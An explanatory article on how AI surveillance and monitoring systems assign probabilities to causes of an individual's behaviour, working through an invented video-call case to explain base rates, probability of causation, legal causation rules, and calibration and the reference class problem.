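# AI systems' probabilistic explanations of individual people's behaviour: calibration, contestation and disclosure

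## What is a probabilistic explanation of a person's behaviour?

A probabilistic explanation of a person's behaviour is a statement that a cause probably explains something the person did, or explains it with a stated likelihood. People often make such statements ("she's probably just tired"). AI systems now make them too, from camera images, voices, screen activity and text, and often give the likelihood as a number. An attribution is the claim that a particular cause explains a particular behaviour. A probabilistic label is an attribution, or a risk category such as "likely impaired", applied to a person with some degree of likelihood.

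Take an invented case. Maria works from home. On a video call her replies come slowly and her words slur. Software analyses the call and shows her manager this list:

- illness or medication, 28%
- tiredness or bad audio, 28%
- alcohol, 19%
- disengagement, 9%
- none of these, 15%

The figures add up to 99 because of rounding. They come from a calculation that weighs how common each cause is against how well it fits slow, slurred speech. Maria is the person described, and her manager is the recipient, the one who reads the attribution or acts on it. Every cause on the list has less than a one-in-three chance, and the odds against alcohol are about four to one, but a manager skimming the list may well remember the word "alcohol" and forget the odds.

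AI systems make inferences of this kind mainly in four settings. In vehicles, cameras and sensors monitor drivers for signs of distraction, drowsiness and intoxication. In workplaces, employers use similar tools on staff. *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a planned study of how cameras pointed at truck drivers affect safety and operations. In classrooms, software uses pupils' faces, posture or clicks to estimate whether they are paying attention. In conversations with chatbots, users ask why a named person, such as a politician or former colleague, behaved as they did.

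### Five steps from a recording to a decision

Getting from a video call to a decision about Maria takes five steps. Systems and their users often run several of them together.

| Step | In Maria's case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording behaviour | Maria paused for three seconds and her consonants ran together | A clean recording from her end of the line |
| Classifying a present state | Maria has alcohol in her blood now | A breath test during the call |
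| Predicting a future event | Maria will make a serious mistake this week | Waiting until the end of the week |
| Naming a cause | Maria slurred because she had been drinking | A breath test, plus grounds for ruling out the other causes |
| Deciding what to do | The manager should ask whether she is well, or end the call, or report her | No test alone; it depends on what each mistake would cost |

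The line "tiredness or bad audio" combines two of these steps. Tiredness would explain why Maria spoke slowly. A bad connection would explain why the recording sounds slurred even though she spoke normally, in which case there is no behaviour to explain.

A system can also identify a person's state correctly but be wrong about what caused their behaviour. Suppose Maria drank a glass of wine at lunch and then had a dental injection that numbed her mouth and made her slur. Classifying her as having alcohol in her body would be correct, and a breath test would confirm it, but attributing her slurred speech to the wine would be wrong. Prediction differs from both classification and attribution, because a model could forecast Maria's mistakes at work well without any information about drink if slurred speech tends to precede such mistakes whatever its cause.

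Which cause to name also depends on the comparison the asker has in mind. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. A new medicine might explain why Maria slurred today but not yesterday. If the question is why she slurred when her colleagues on the same call did not, the answer could as easily be her microphone. Miller also found that people expect one or two causes, never the complete set, and that they find statistics unsatisfying without a causal explanation. A manager who receives five percentages is therefore likely to want one cause, and may pick it himself.

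A system can act on a person's behaviour without naming its cause, as the driver distraction warnings required by European car regulation do. Since 7 July 2026 every new car on sale in the EU has needed a system that warns distracted drivers, which makes in-cabin cameras and sensors a critical requirement, according to *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026). The warning comes when the driver's gaze drifts for more than three to six seconds, depending on speed, according to Reason's *European cars are spying on their drivers* (2026). The system records gaze, classifies the driver as distracted and sounds an alert, whether the driver was reading a text message or looking round at a crying child.

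A 2021 US law requires cars to have technology that can "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired", or detect too much alcohol in the blood, and then prevent or limit driving. The law therefore covers both classifying the driver and deciding what to do about it. Combining the two may be defensible for the car itself, since a driver too ill to steer is as dangerous as a drunk one, but it is a poor model for a police officer or an employer, to whom the cause of the impairment matters a great deal. The US road safety regulator was due to write detailed rules by 2024 but has not yet done so and, Reason reports, now aims to finish by 2027.

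Organisations can also detect a behaviour before they have decided how to respond to it. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Catching Driver Fatigue is One Thing* (2026), an article sponsored by a fleet-camera business, reports that truck fleets have got better at detecting drowsiness, but few have worked out what to do next. A drowsiness alert doesn't settle whether to wake the driver, order him off the road, change his shifts or discipline him. The last two decisions depend on why he is drowsy.

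### Causes in the person and causes in the situation

Attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour, goes back to the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider. His 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* separated causes in the person from causes in their environment. Macmillan's textbook section *4.2 Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* uses the example of a student who fails a physics exam. Low intelligence and lack of effort are causes inside him, while an unfair exam would be a cause outside him.

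The choice of categories in Maria's list tilts the explanation towards her before anyone calculates a probability. Illness, medication, tiredness, alcohol and disengagement are all internal to Maria. Bad audio is the only listed cause outside her, and it shares a category with tiredness. A hostile question, a second conversation in the room, or a meeting in a language she speaks badly could count only under "none of these".

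Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that later researchers misread Heider, and that his analysis centred on the distinction between intentional and unintentional behaviour. A person can be the source of something without intending it, as when someone is sad at the thought of a dead brother. This distinction matters for Maria because illness and disengagement are both causes "in the person", but a manager will tend to see illness as a misfortune and disengagement as something she chose. Alcohol falls between the two, because she would presumably have chosen to drink but not to slur her speech.

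The best-known finding in the field is that people attribute too much of someone's behaviour to the person and too little to the situation. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), subjects read or heard someone's opinions on a controversial topic and then estimated that person's true attitude. In the classic version, which *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) describes in detail, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. Even when they learned that an instructor had assigned the position, they thought the writer partly believed it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. Its most famous explanation is the fundamental attribution error, the idea that observers give too little causal weight to situations and too much to dispositions.

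The effect seems reliable. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that the 2018 project Many Labs 2 successfully repeated one such study. Walker and colleagues think the effect is mostly not an error. They argue that researchers have judged people against a standard that wrongly assumes an instruction fully determines what the writer does. When one psychologist told university students to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied. If fierce opponents sometimes refuse, a writer who complies is a little less likely to be a fierce opponent, so an unbiased reader should shift slightly towards the view in the essay.

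Their model puts this in one line. Let *a* be the probability that a person acts in a certain way, *s* the push from the situation and *d* the push from the person's own disposition:

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

Zero means no push either way. In their example, a museum visitor with *d* = 1 and nobody watching puts money in the donation jar 73% of the time. If the figure rises to 92% when an attendant stands by the jar, the attendant's presence is worth about 1.5 on the same scale. An observer who sees the donation and knows the situation can then reason backwards to the visitor's generosity. Suppose half of all visitors would donate unprompted, so that average generosity is zero. After one donation, the best estimate of that visitor's generosity is:

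- 0.39 if there was no pressure
- 0.75 if the jar was missing and the visitor left money anyway
- 0.08 if the attendant had just pleaded that the museum was in financial trouble

Pressure shrinks the inference about the person. It removes the inference altogether only when practically nobody could refuse.

The model also accounts for a result that a general habit of blaming the person would not predict. In a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone, readers knew the writer's real opinion and judged how much the situation had influenced the writer. They inferred situational pressure even when the opinion alone could explain the essay. In the model, readers infer the situation from the essay and the known opinion by the same reasoning they use to infer the opinion when the situation is known.

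The defence has limits. Walker and colleagues show that the pattern of judgements matches unbiased reasoning, but they deliberately did not fit the model's parameters to the data. They concede that readers could produce the same pattern by making two errors, wrongly believing that an instruction determines the essay and then failing to discount the writer's attitude anyway. They find this less plausible because it is more complicated, but that argument does not test it. They also allow that people may misjudge the strength of particular kinds of pressure.

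That last concession applies to Maria. It is reasonable to draw some conclusion about her from her speech, but the conclusion can be no better than the estimate of her situation, *s*. That estimate is a guess if the software has no information about her connection, her workload or the question she has just heard. If the software treats a difficult situation as a neutral one, it will overstate the causes in her. Some designers recognise this problem. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 design sessions with 26 industry practitioners on products that would infer passing mental states, such as frustration or an intention to disengage from a task. One of its three recommendations is that such products take account of the social context that shapes those states. This is advice for future products, not evidence that present ones do so.

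Even when an estimate is good, readers' preferences affect which explanation they accept. *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, by Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, uses the example of a speeding driver. People are satisfied by "she was late for a meeting" or "her speedometer was broken". They are less satisfied by an explanation that combines three sufficient reasons, and a fact that gives her no reason to speed explains nothing. In two of the paper's three experiments, people favoured explanations that were simple and that made the behaviour rational. In the third, where the explanations varied in what the person knew, only rationality seemed to count. An explanation can satisfy both preferences and still be false. Maria could be both tired and on medication, and a reader who wants a single cause may pass over the combination. A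 manager who thinks her slow replies are deliberate may likewise find disengagement a satisfying explanation, although the software assigns it a probability of only 9%.

### Base rates and errors

Four terms describe how often a system that labels people is wrong. In another invented example, a company runs an alcohol detector on 10,000 video calls, and the speaker is drunk in 100 of them.

- The **base rate** is how common the condition is before any evidence about the individual comes in: here, 1%.
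- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the detector flags. If it flags 90 of the 100 drunk speakers, its sensitivity is 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. If it passes 8,910 of the 9,900 sober speakers, its specificity is also 90%.
- A **false positive** is a flag on someone who does not have the condition. The remaining 990 sober speakers are false positives.

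The detector has raised 1,080 flags, and 90 of them are right. So a speaker it flags has about an 8% chance of being drunk, even though it correctly classifies nine out of ten drunk speakers and nine out of ten sober ones. Where the base rate of drunkenness is 20%, the same detector flags 1,800 drunk speakers and 800 sober ones, so a flag is right about 69% of the time.

This is why "90% accurate" is little use for judging any one person without the base rate, and why rare conditions are hard to police by machine. Most car journeys have a sober driver, so a detector that could stop a car would need very high specificity to avoid stranding many sober people. The phrase "accurately identify" in the US law doesn't specify how high.

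### Calibration, disclosure and contestation

Three norms apply when people use software to explain one person's behaviour to another. Calibration concerns whether the software's probabilities match actual frequencies. Across all the calls where it puts alcohol at 19%, alcohol should turn out to be the cause in about 19 of every 100. Disclosure concerns what Maria learns, including that software analysed her call, which causes it listed and who saw them. Contestation concerns whether she can challenge the attribution, or a decision based on it, with a real chance of changing it.

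Meeting one of these norms does not guarantee that the others are met. Maria cannot dispute a list she has never seen, so contestation needs disclosure. Good calibration does not make contestation unnecessary, because anyone who reads a well-calibrated 19% as "drunk" will be wrong about most of the people given that figure. If Maria shows the next day that she had just started a new medicine, her evidence corrects her own case, but only a check on many cases could establish whether the 19% is accurate across thousands of other calls.

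## Can a probability be given to the cause of one person's behaviour?

Anyone can calculate a probability for the cause of one person's behaviour if they have two sets of numbers: how common each possible cause is, and how often people speak or act that way when it is present. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

P(cause | speech) = P(cause) × P(speech | cause) ÷ P(speech)

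P(cause) is the prior, here the base rate of the cause. P(speech | cause) is the chance of slow, slurred speech when that cause is present. P(speech) is the overall chance of such speech, found by multiplying each cause's prior by its P(speech | cause) and adding the results.

The rule is easier to follow with counts of calls than with percentages, so this example uses 100,000 imagined calls like Maria's. It assumes that exactly one entry on the list applies to each call. All the inputs are invented.

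| Cause | Prior | Calls | Chance of such speech | Calls with such speech | Share of those calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.5% | 500 | 40% | 200 | 18.8% |
| Illness or medication | 2% | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | 28.2% |
| Tiredness or bad audio | 10% | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 28.2% |
| Disengagement | 5% | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 9.4% |
| None of these | 82.5% | 82,500 | 0.2% | 165 | 15.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100,000 | | 1,065 | 100% |

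Alcohol fits the evidence far better than any other cause on the list, but it ranks third because its base rate is low. That base rate is a guess, and raising it from 0.5% to 1% would increase alcohol's share from 19% to 32%. Few employers could say which base rate is closer to the truth. It also depends on the reference class, since calls after a Friday lunch may differ from calls in general.

### Causes missing from the list

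If the designer had thought only of alcohol and "none of these", the table would shrink to 365 calls with slurred speech, 200 of them from drunk speakers, and alcohol's share would rise to 54.8%. From the same recording, the software would then report that Maria had probably been drinking.

The odds between alcohol and "none of these" are 200 to 165 in both versions, but 700 slurred calls with other explanations are no longer in the total. Alcohol would also reach 54.8% if Maria had proved that she was well, rested, attentive and on a good line. Leaving a cause off the list therefore has the same effect on the calculation as ruling it out with evidence.

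A short list doesn't have to produce this error. Of the 99,500 calls without alcohol, 865 (about 0.87%) contain slurred speech. A detector with only two categories, "alcohol" and "anything else", would still give 18.8% if its designers had measured that 0.87% on ordinary calls. It would overestimate the probability of alcohol if they had compared drunk speakers only with healthy, alert people on good connections, who slur 0.2% of the time. The "anything else" category therefore has to include people who are ill or tired or have bad connections.

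Courts face the same difficulty when an expert identifies a cause by ruling out the alternatives. *Differential Etiology*, an article by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues on how US courts infer the cause of one person's illness from group data, discusses a plaintiff who blamed benzene for a rare leukaemia. The trial judge noted that 70 to 80% of such leukaemias have no known cause. Ruling out smoking and obesity therefore did little to show that benzene was the cause, because the main alternative was an unknown cause, which nobody could rule out.

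Omitted causes also distort models that never list causes at all. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use a standard result from regression, the method of fitting a line that predicts an outcome from other measurements. Suppose an outcome depends on X₁ and X₂, with true coefficients β₁ and β₂, but the model includes only X₁. Its fitted slope b₁ is then off by

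b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) ÷ Var(X₁)

The estimated effect of X₁ includes whatever part of X₂'s contribution is correlated with X₁. Suppose X₁ is how slowly an employee replies, X₂ is her workload, and the outcome is missed deadlines. If a heavy workload both slows replies and delays projects, slow replies will predict missed deadlines even when β₁ is zero. The forecast may be good enough to use, but an employer would be wrong to read it as a measure of disengagement when the employee is overloaded.

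### "Had been drinking" and "slurred because of drinking"

The table estimates the probability that Maria had been drinking, but not the probability that drinking made her slur. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with Juanita, who developed diabetes and may have taken the cholesterol drug Lipitor. They call inferring from her diabetes whether she took the drug "backcasting", which is usually done with Bayes' rule. In attribution, everyone already agrees that she took the drug and has diabetes, and the only unknown is whether the drug caused her diabetes.

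With the invented figures, the distinction hardly matters for alcohol. If 0.2% of people slur without any of the listed causes, about one of the 500 drunk speakers would have slurred anyway, so roughly 199 of the 200 slurred calls would not have been slurred without alcohol. For disengagement, about ten of the 100 would have sounded that way anyway. The distinction matters much more when another cause is present, such as the dental injection that numbed Maria's mouth after her glass of wine.

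### The probability of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity for this second question. His "probability of necessity", which statisticians often call the probability of causation, is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

PN = P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = false | X = true, Y = true)

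where X is the cause, Y the effect, and Y<sub>x′</sub> the value that Y would have taken had X been absent.

Applying the definition requires deciding what "absent" means. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, point out that a woman who took two aspirins for a headache might otherwise have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. Maria might have drunk water instead of wine, or half a glass. Each alternative can give a different answer.

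Once someone has fixed the alternative, the calculation uses the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of the effect among people with the cause divided by the rate among people without it. Under two assumptions the answer is exact:

PN = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

One assumption is that exposure is as good as random, meaning that without the drink, the people who drank would have slurred as often as those who didn't drink. The other is that the cause never prevents the effect in anyone. A nervous speaker who mumbles when sober but talks clearly after a glass of wine would violate this assumption.

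Suppose half of people with a numbed mouth slur when sober and 60% slur after a glass of wine. The relative risk is 1.2, and the formula gives 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%. Of every 60 people who slur after wine and an injection, 50 would have slurred without the wine.

If wine steadies some speakers, the formula gives only a minimum. Among 100 people who had both, 60 slur and 40 speak clearly. Fifty of the 100 would have slurred sober, and those 50 could include all 40 who now speak clearly, which leaves only ten of the 60 who would have slurred anyway. The wine would then have made the difference for 50 of the 60, or 83%. In general the limits are:

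max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(no effect | no cause) ÷ P(effect | cause))

So even if we confirm that Maria drank the wine, know both rates exactly and can treat exposure as random, the probability that the wine made her slur could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Testing a million more people would not narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same person on the same occasion both with and without the wine.

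Knowing how a cause works can narrow the range of possible probabilities. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that aspirin cured a given person who took it and recovered is between 60% and 100%. Sanders and colleagues add a hypothetical gene to this example. Half the population has a variant that makes aspirin always prevent recovery, though 24% of them would recover untreated. The other half never recover untreated, but 60% of them recover with aspirin. The overall rates are still 30% and 12%, but anyone who recovered after taking aspirin must belong to the second group, so the probability that aspirin cured them is 100%.

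If exposure can't be assumed to be as good as random, neither an experiment alone nor a survey alone can limit the range of probabilities that it caused the outcome. Tian and Pearl use invented figures for a drug and deaths to show that the two together can. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, as do 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The relative risk is only about 1.14, and by the simple formula the drug causes 12.5% of deaths among its users. Outside the experiment, 1,000 patients choose the drug and two die, while another 1,000 refuse it and 28 die. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The patients who refused it account for all 28, so none of the users would have died without it, and the drug caused both deaths among them.

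*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a single theorem that gives the narrowest such limits that experimental and observational data allow, for causes and effects that fall into any number of distinct categories. If the limits for Maria are wide, then, a better formula cannot narrow them using the same two kinds of data. For some causes the experimental data will always be missing, since an experimenter can give volunteers wine but can hardly make them disengaged.

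### Why courts look for a doubled risk

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The fraction (RR − 1) ÷ RR exceeds one half when the relative risk (RR) is above 2, so a rule of thumb in lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances is that a relative risk above 2 meets this standard. Laleng and Feeny (2022), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, illustrate it with two groups of 1,000 people. Fifty exposed people and 25 unexposed people fall ill, so 25 of the 50 exposed cases would have happened anyway. The odds that the exposure caused any one of those 50 cases are therefore even, and with a higher relative risk the exposure would be the more likely cause.

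The 1994 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US federal judges, gave a relative risk of 2.0 as the threshold, according to a passage quoted on the legal blog Schachtman Law. Sanders and colleagues report that US courts have been receptive to the idea that a relative risk above 2 can prove causation, and that a few have refused expert testimony based on a lower figure. In the litigation over Lipitor, one woman's expert put the drug's relative risk for diabetes at 1.6 and conceded that studies had found much higher figures for other factors, including 12 for the amount of weight the woman had gained as an adult. The judge excluded the testimony. In England, Lady Justice Smith endorsed a "doubles the risk" test in the Court of Appeal in 2009. When the case reached the Supreme Court two years later, Lord Rodger told courts not to follow the test, but lawyers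 were still arguing for it in 2021.

The rule is sound in only one direction. If exposure is as good as random, a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of causation above one half, whether or not the exposure protects some people, but a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that it is below one half, because 1 − 1/RR is only the lower limit. Laleng and Feeny's test case is a woman who develops a blood clot after a long flight, with a relative risk of 1.7 and an insurance policy that excludes clots from long flights. The lower limit is 41% and, because clots are rare, the upper limit is 100%, so the relative risk doesn't show that the insurer is wrong to blame the flight.

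The rule also miscounts harms that a cause brings forward. Courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have come later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. An example in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* has two exposed people, A and B, each with an unexposed twin. A and A's twin both die during the study, but A dies first. B and B's twin survive. One death in each group makes the relative risk 1, so the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the exposure hastened A's death. A sleep monitor could make the same mistake about a night-shift driver whose medicine made him nod off at two o'clock instead of four.

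Other critics object more to the formula's inputs than to the formula itself. A relative risk from a weak study, or from people unlike the claimant, is a poor guide to the claimant's case. Sanders and colleagues accept the logic of the rule about relative risks above 2, but want courts to check the underlying research and whether the claimant had a higher or lower dose than the people studied. These objections are at least as strong for workplace software, because a drug trial has a control group and a recorded dose, while an estimate of how often disengaged people slur may have neither. Dawid and colleagues sympathise with any judge who must rule on the balance of probabilities when the best available conclusion is that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

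### When two causes act together

Maria's list treats the causes as exclusive, so their shares add up to 100%, but probabilities of causation do not have to. Sanders and colleagues use rough figures for lung cancer: a relative risk of 5 for people exposed to asbestos, 10 for long-term smokers, and perhaps 50 for long-term smokers exposed to asbestos. The figure of 50 assumes that the risks multiply, and recent reviews suggest the true combined risk is somewhat lower.

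Suppose a group of smokers exposed to asbestos develops 50 cancers, and a group of unexposed non-smokers of the same size would have developed one. Without the asbestos, the smokers would have developed ten, so asbestos was necessary for 40 of the 50 cancers, or 80%. Without the smoking, they would have developed five, so smoking was necessary for 45, or 90%. The percentages sum to 170% because 36 of the cancers needed both causes and are correctly counted in both calculations.

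Dawid and colleagues therefore advise against calling smoking "the cause" of a smoker's cancer when one can defend only "a cause". Maria's slurring might likewise have required both the wine and a new antihistamine. A list that divides the probability between "alcohol" and "medication" cannot represent that case unless the designer adds a row for the combination and estimates its prior probability and the chance that it would produce slurring.

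The test also sometimes excludes a real cause. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire was necessary. US tort law makes an exception here and treats each fire as a cause.

Shares that add up to 100% are convenient when someone has to pay. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* lists the Shapley value among the ways to produce them. This method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Asbestos adds 4 to the baseline risk if it comes first and 40 if it comes after smoking, an average of 22. Smoking adds 9 or 45, an average of 27. Asbestos therefore gets 45% of the blame and smoking 55%. This is a reasonable way to divide a payment, but splitting the joint effect equally is a convention that no study of cancer could confirm or refute.

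### Why recordings alone cannot identify the cause

All these calculations began with numbers that somebody supplied. Could software work them out for itself from enough recordings? Mukundan and colleagues give a short proof that it could not, unless something else restricts the possible answers. Let *o* stand for everything observed, including recorded outcomes, and *z* for the hidden cause. Any complete model of both has the form

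p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) q(*z* | *o*)

Here p(*o*) is how often each observation occurs, and q(*z* | *o*) is how the model divides each observation among the hidden causes. For each observation, the values of q must sum to 1, so adding up p(*o*)q(*z* | *o*) over all the causes gives p(*o*), whatever q is. So two models can disagree completely about *z* and still fit the recordings equally well, even perfectly.

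Maria's table shows how this happens. Suppose a rival model puts alcohol at 0.1% of calls instead of 0.5%, and illness or medication at 2.4% instead of 2%, with just over 19% of the illness or medication calls slurred. Alcohol then accounts for 40 slurred calls instead of 200, and illness or medication for 460 instead of 300, so the total is still 1,065. If slurring sounds the same whatever its cause, recordings can't show which model is right, but the probability that Maria had been drinking is 19% in the original model and 4% in the rival.

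Another million recordings would make the estimate of 1,065 more precise but would not help choose between the models. Publishing the software's code would show which model it uses, but not whether that model is right. A prior can be used to select one, but the recordings then play no part in the choice. Labels giving the cause of the slurring help only if they come from an independent check on that cause. Software trained on managers' past guesses about why people slurred will learn to predict what managers would guess.

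The argument is elementary, and it still allows hidden causes to be identified. Mukundan and colleagues say that justified restrictions, or new kinds of evidence, can settle what the original observations left open. Their example of a sound inference is detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible signs, and researchers compared the software's results with ophthalmologists' judgements. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions set out such evidence for each claim in a document called a Validity Case.

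A breath test would provide a new kind of evidence about Maria. A reliable negative result would remove the 200 alcohol calls from the table and raise the probability of illness or medication from 28% to 35%. A positive result would establish only that she had been drinking. Breath tests on a random sample of callers would measure the 0.5% and the 40% directly, which no number of recordings can do.

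A personal baseline guards against a different mistake, which is to treat a person's usual behaviour as a sign that something is wrong. Suppose Maria has a speech impediment and slurs on one call in five when nothing is wrong. Even if drinking were certain to make her slur, and no other cause made her slur more than usual, alcohol's share of the probability would be only about 2.5%. If her speech is normally clear, the baseline shows that something has changed today but does not identify the cause.

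The easiest way to get new evidence is to ask Maria. Dawid and colleagues observe that someone who sees a woman take an aspirin may infer that her headache is bad, while she already knows how bad it is. Maria likewise knows whether she has been to the dentist, started a new medicine or had a child shouting in the next room. But she has a motive to hide a drink, so her denial of the wine is weaker evidence than her account of the dentist, which an appointment card could confirm.

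## What does it take for such probabilities to be calibrated?

Nobody can check a 19% chance of alcohol against Maria's call alone, because she either was intoxicated or was not, so a test of calibration takes many calls. Let s(X) be the probability that the software gives person X, and let Y be 1 if that person was intoxicated and 0 if not. The software is calibrated if, for every probability r that it gives,

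P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r

A reliability table compares each stated probability with the share of people given that probability who turned out to be intoxicated. In this invented example, 7,300 people each made one call and then took a breath test.

| Stated probability | People | Intoxicated | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 50% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
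| 80% | 100 | 62 | 62% |

The first two figures are calibrated and the last two are too high. Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed shares, weighted by the number of people in each row. Here the error is only 0.4 percentage points, although the 80% figure is off by 18. The average mostly reflects the low probabilities, which most people get. An employer is more likely to act on the few high ones, so the full table is better evidence. The same test applies to the confidence figures that chatbots attach to their explanations.

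A probability can be calibrated for a group as a whole but wrong for a subgroup. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 people a 20% probability of being intoxicated, and 100 of them have a speech disorder. Two of those 100 were intoxicated, as were 198 of the other 900 (22%). The total is 200, so the 20% figure is calibrated, but it is ten times the actual rate for people with the disorder and slightly too low for the others.

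### Why calibration alone is cheap

Software can be perfectly calibrated without analysing anyone's speech. If 20% of callers are intoxicated, a program that gives every caller a 20% probability of being intoxicated is calibrated for as long as that base rate holds. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that always forecasting the average chance of rain is calibrated, but that more refined forecasts are more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to people who have the condition than to people who don't.

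The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared gap between the probability *p* given to each person and the outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0:

B = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. If *n*ₖ people receive the probability *p*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of them have the condition, the score splits into two parts:

B = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ)

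The first part is the penalty for poor calibration. The second part shrinks as the software gets better at sorting people into groups where nearly everyone or nearly no one has the condition. Here are three invented programs, each applied to 1,000 people of whom 200 are intoxicated. The second and third programs pick out the same 200 people as high-risk. Of those, 160 are intoxicated, as are 40 of the remaining 800.

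| Probabilities given | Calibration penalty | Second part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to everyone | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 80% to the high-risk group, 5% to the rest | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 90% to the high-risk group, 25% to the rest | 0.034 | 0.070 | 0.104 |

The third program is badly calibrated but still outperforms the first. Its owner can easily fix the calibration by replacing 90% with 80% and 25% with 5%. No such change could improve the first program, because it has no information that distinguishes one person from another.

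A Brier score means little without the base rate. When only 1% of callers are intoxicated, a program that predicts 0% for everyone scores 0.01, which looks nearly perfect. A fair report compares a program's score with the score from always predicting the base rate.

### The reference class problem

A caller with a speech disorder could reasonably object that her probability is 2%, not 20%. But she may also be 58, work nights and be calling on a Friday afternoon, and each of those groups has its own frequency. The logician John Venn wrote in 1866 that every individual has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach later called the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises for every major interpretation of probability, including those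 that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and that a theory of the "right" class was unlikely to be found.

Narrowing a class eventually leaves too few people to compare, which is a problem for the natural answer of using the narrowest class available. For example, nobody else shares Maria's age, job, new medicine, dental appointment and microphone.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness often ask for calibration within groups, so that a score corresponds to the same frequency among, say, black and white people. Many say that the score then "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it does not. In her example, a young woman called Emily gets a risk score of 8. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Among people with a score of 8, the outcome occurs in:

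- 80% of white people
- 80% of 20-year-olds
- 67.5% of women
- 70% of white 20-year-old women

Emily belongs to all four groups, and calibration by race and age doesn't determine which group's figure applies to her. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for her could look up its frequency directly and wouldn't need the calibration guarantee.

Adding more groups can't make an imperfect predictor calibrated in every group, because one can always form a group from the people it got wrong. In the example of the 1,000 callers, the 200 who were intoxicated form such a group, since each received a probability of only 20%. Nobody could identify that group before the breath tests, so the proof alone need not worry an employer much. Emily's case is more troubling, since her sex is known in advance and bears on the result. Still, 2% is a better estimate than 20% for a caller with a speech disorder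 if the disorder caused the software's error. Calibration within groups can correct errors that someone has thought to look for, though it can't establish what a score means for one person.

### Calibration in many groups at once

*Multicalibration* requires approximate calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that this is possible for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. A developer could list people with speech disorders, speakers with each accent, users of cheap microphones, and every combination of these that is common enough. The software in the example would then have to assign about 2% to callers with the disorder and 22% to the others.

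Multicalibration takes more data, however. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that when the list of groups may lengthen as the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of cases required grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many cases instead of 100 times. If the list is short and fixed, the number grows only as 1/ε². The guarantee also covers only large groups that somebody has listed, so it may not protect a caller with a rare disorder. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make individual predictions more accurate, but holds that it only approaches a solution to the reference class problem.

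### When equally good models disagree

Two models can perform equally well across a population and still give the same person very different probabilities. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, shows this with an example of six patients, three of whom will suffer some event. A method sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom suffer the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to sort the patients like this, all with identical calibration and discrimination, but every patient is in the high-risk group in some and the low-risk group in others.

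Real models behave in a similar way. Stern reports a 1995 comparison, led by Stanley Lemeshow, of two models that predicted deaths among 11,320 intensive-care patients. The two had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. For 19.8% of patients, though, their estimates were more than 20 points apart, and for another 19.1% they were 10 to 20 points apart. One model used 12 risk factors and the other used 13, but they had only three in common.

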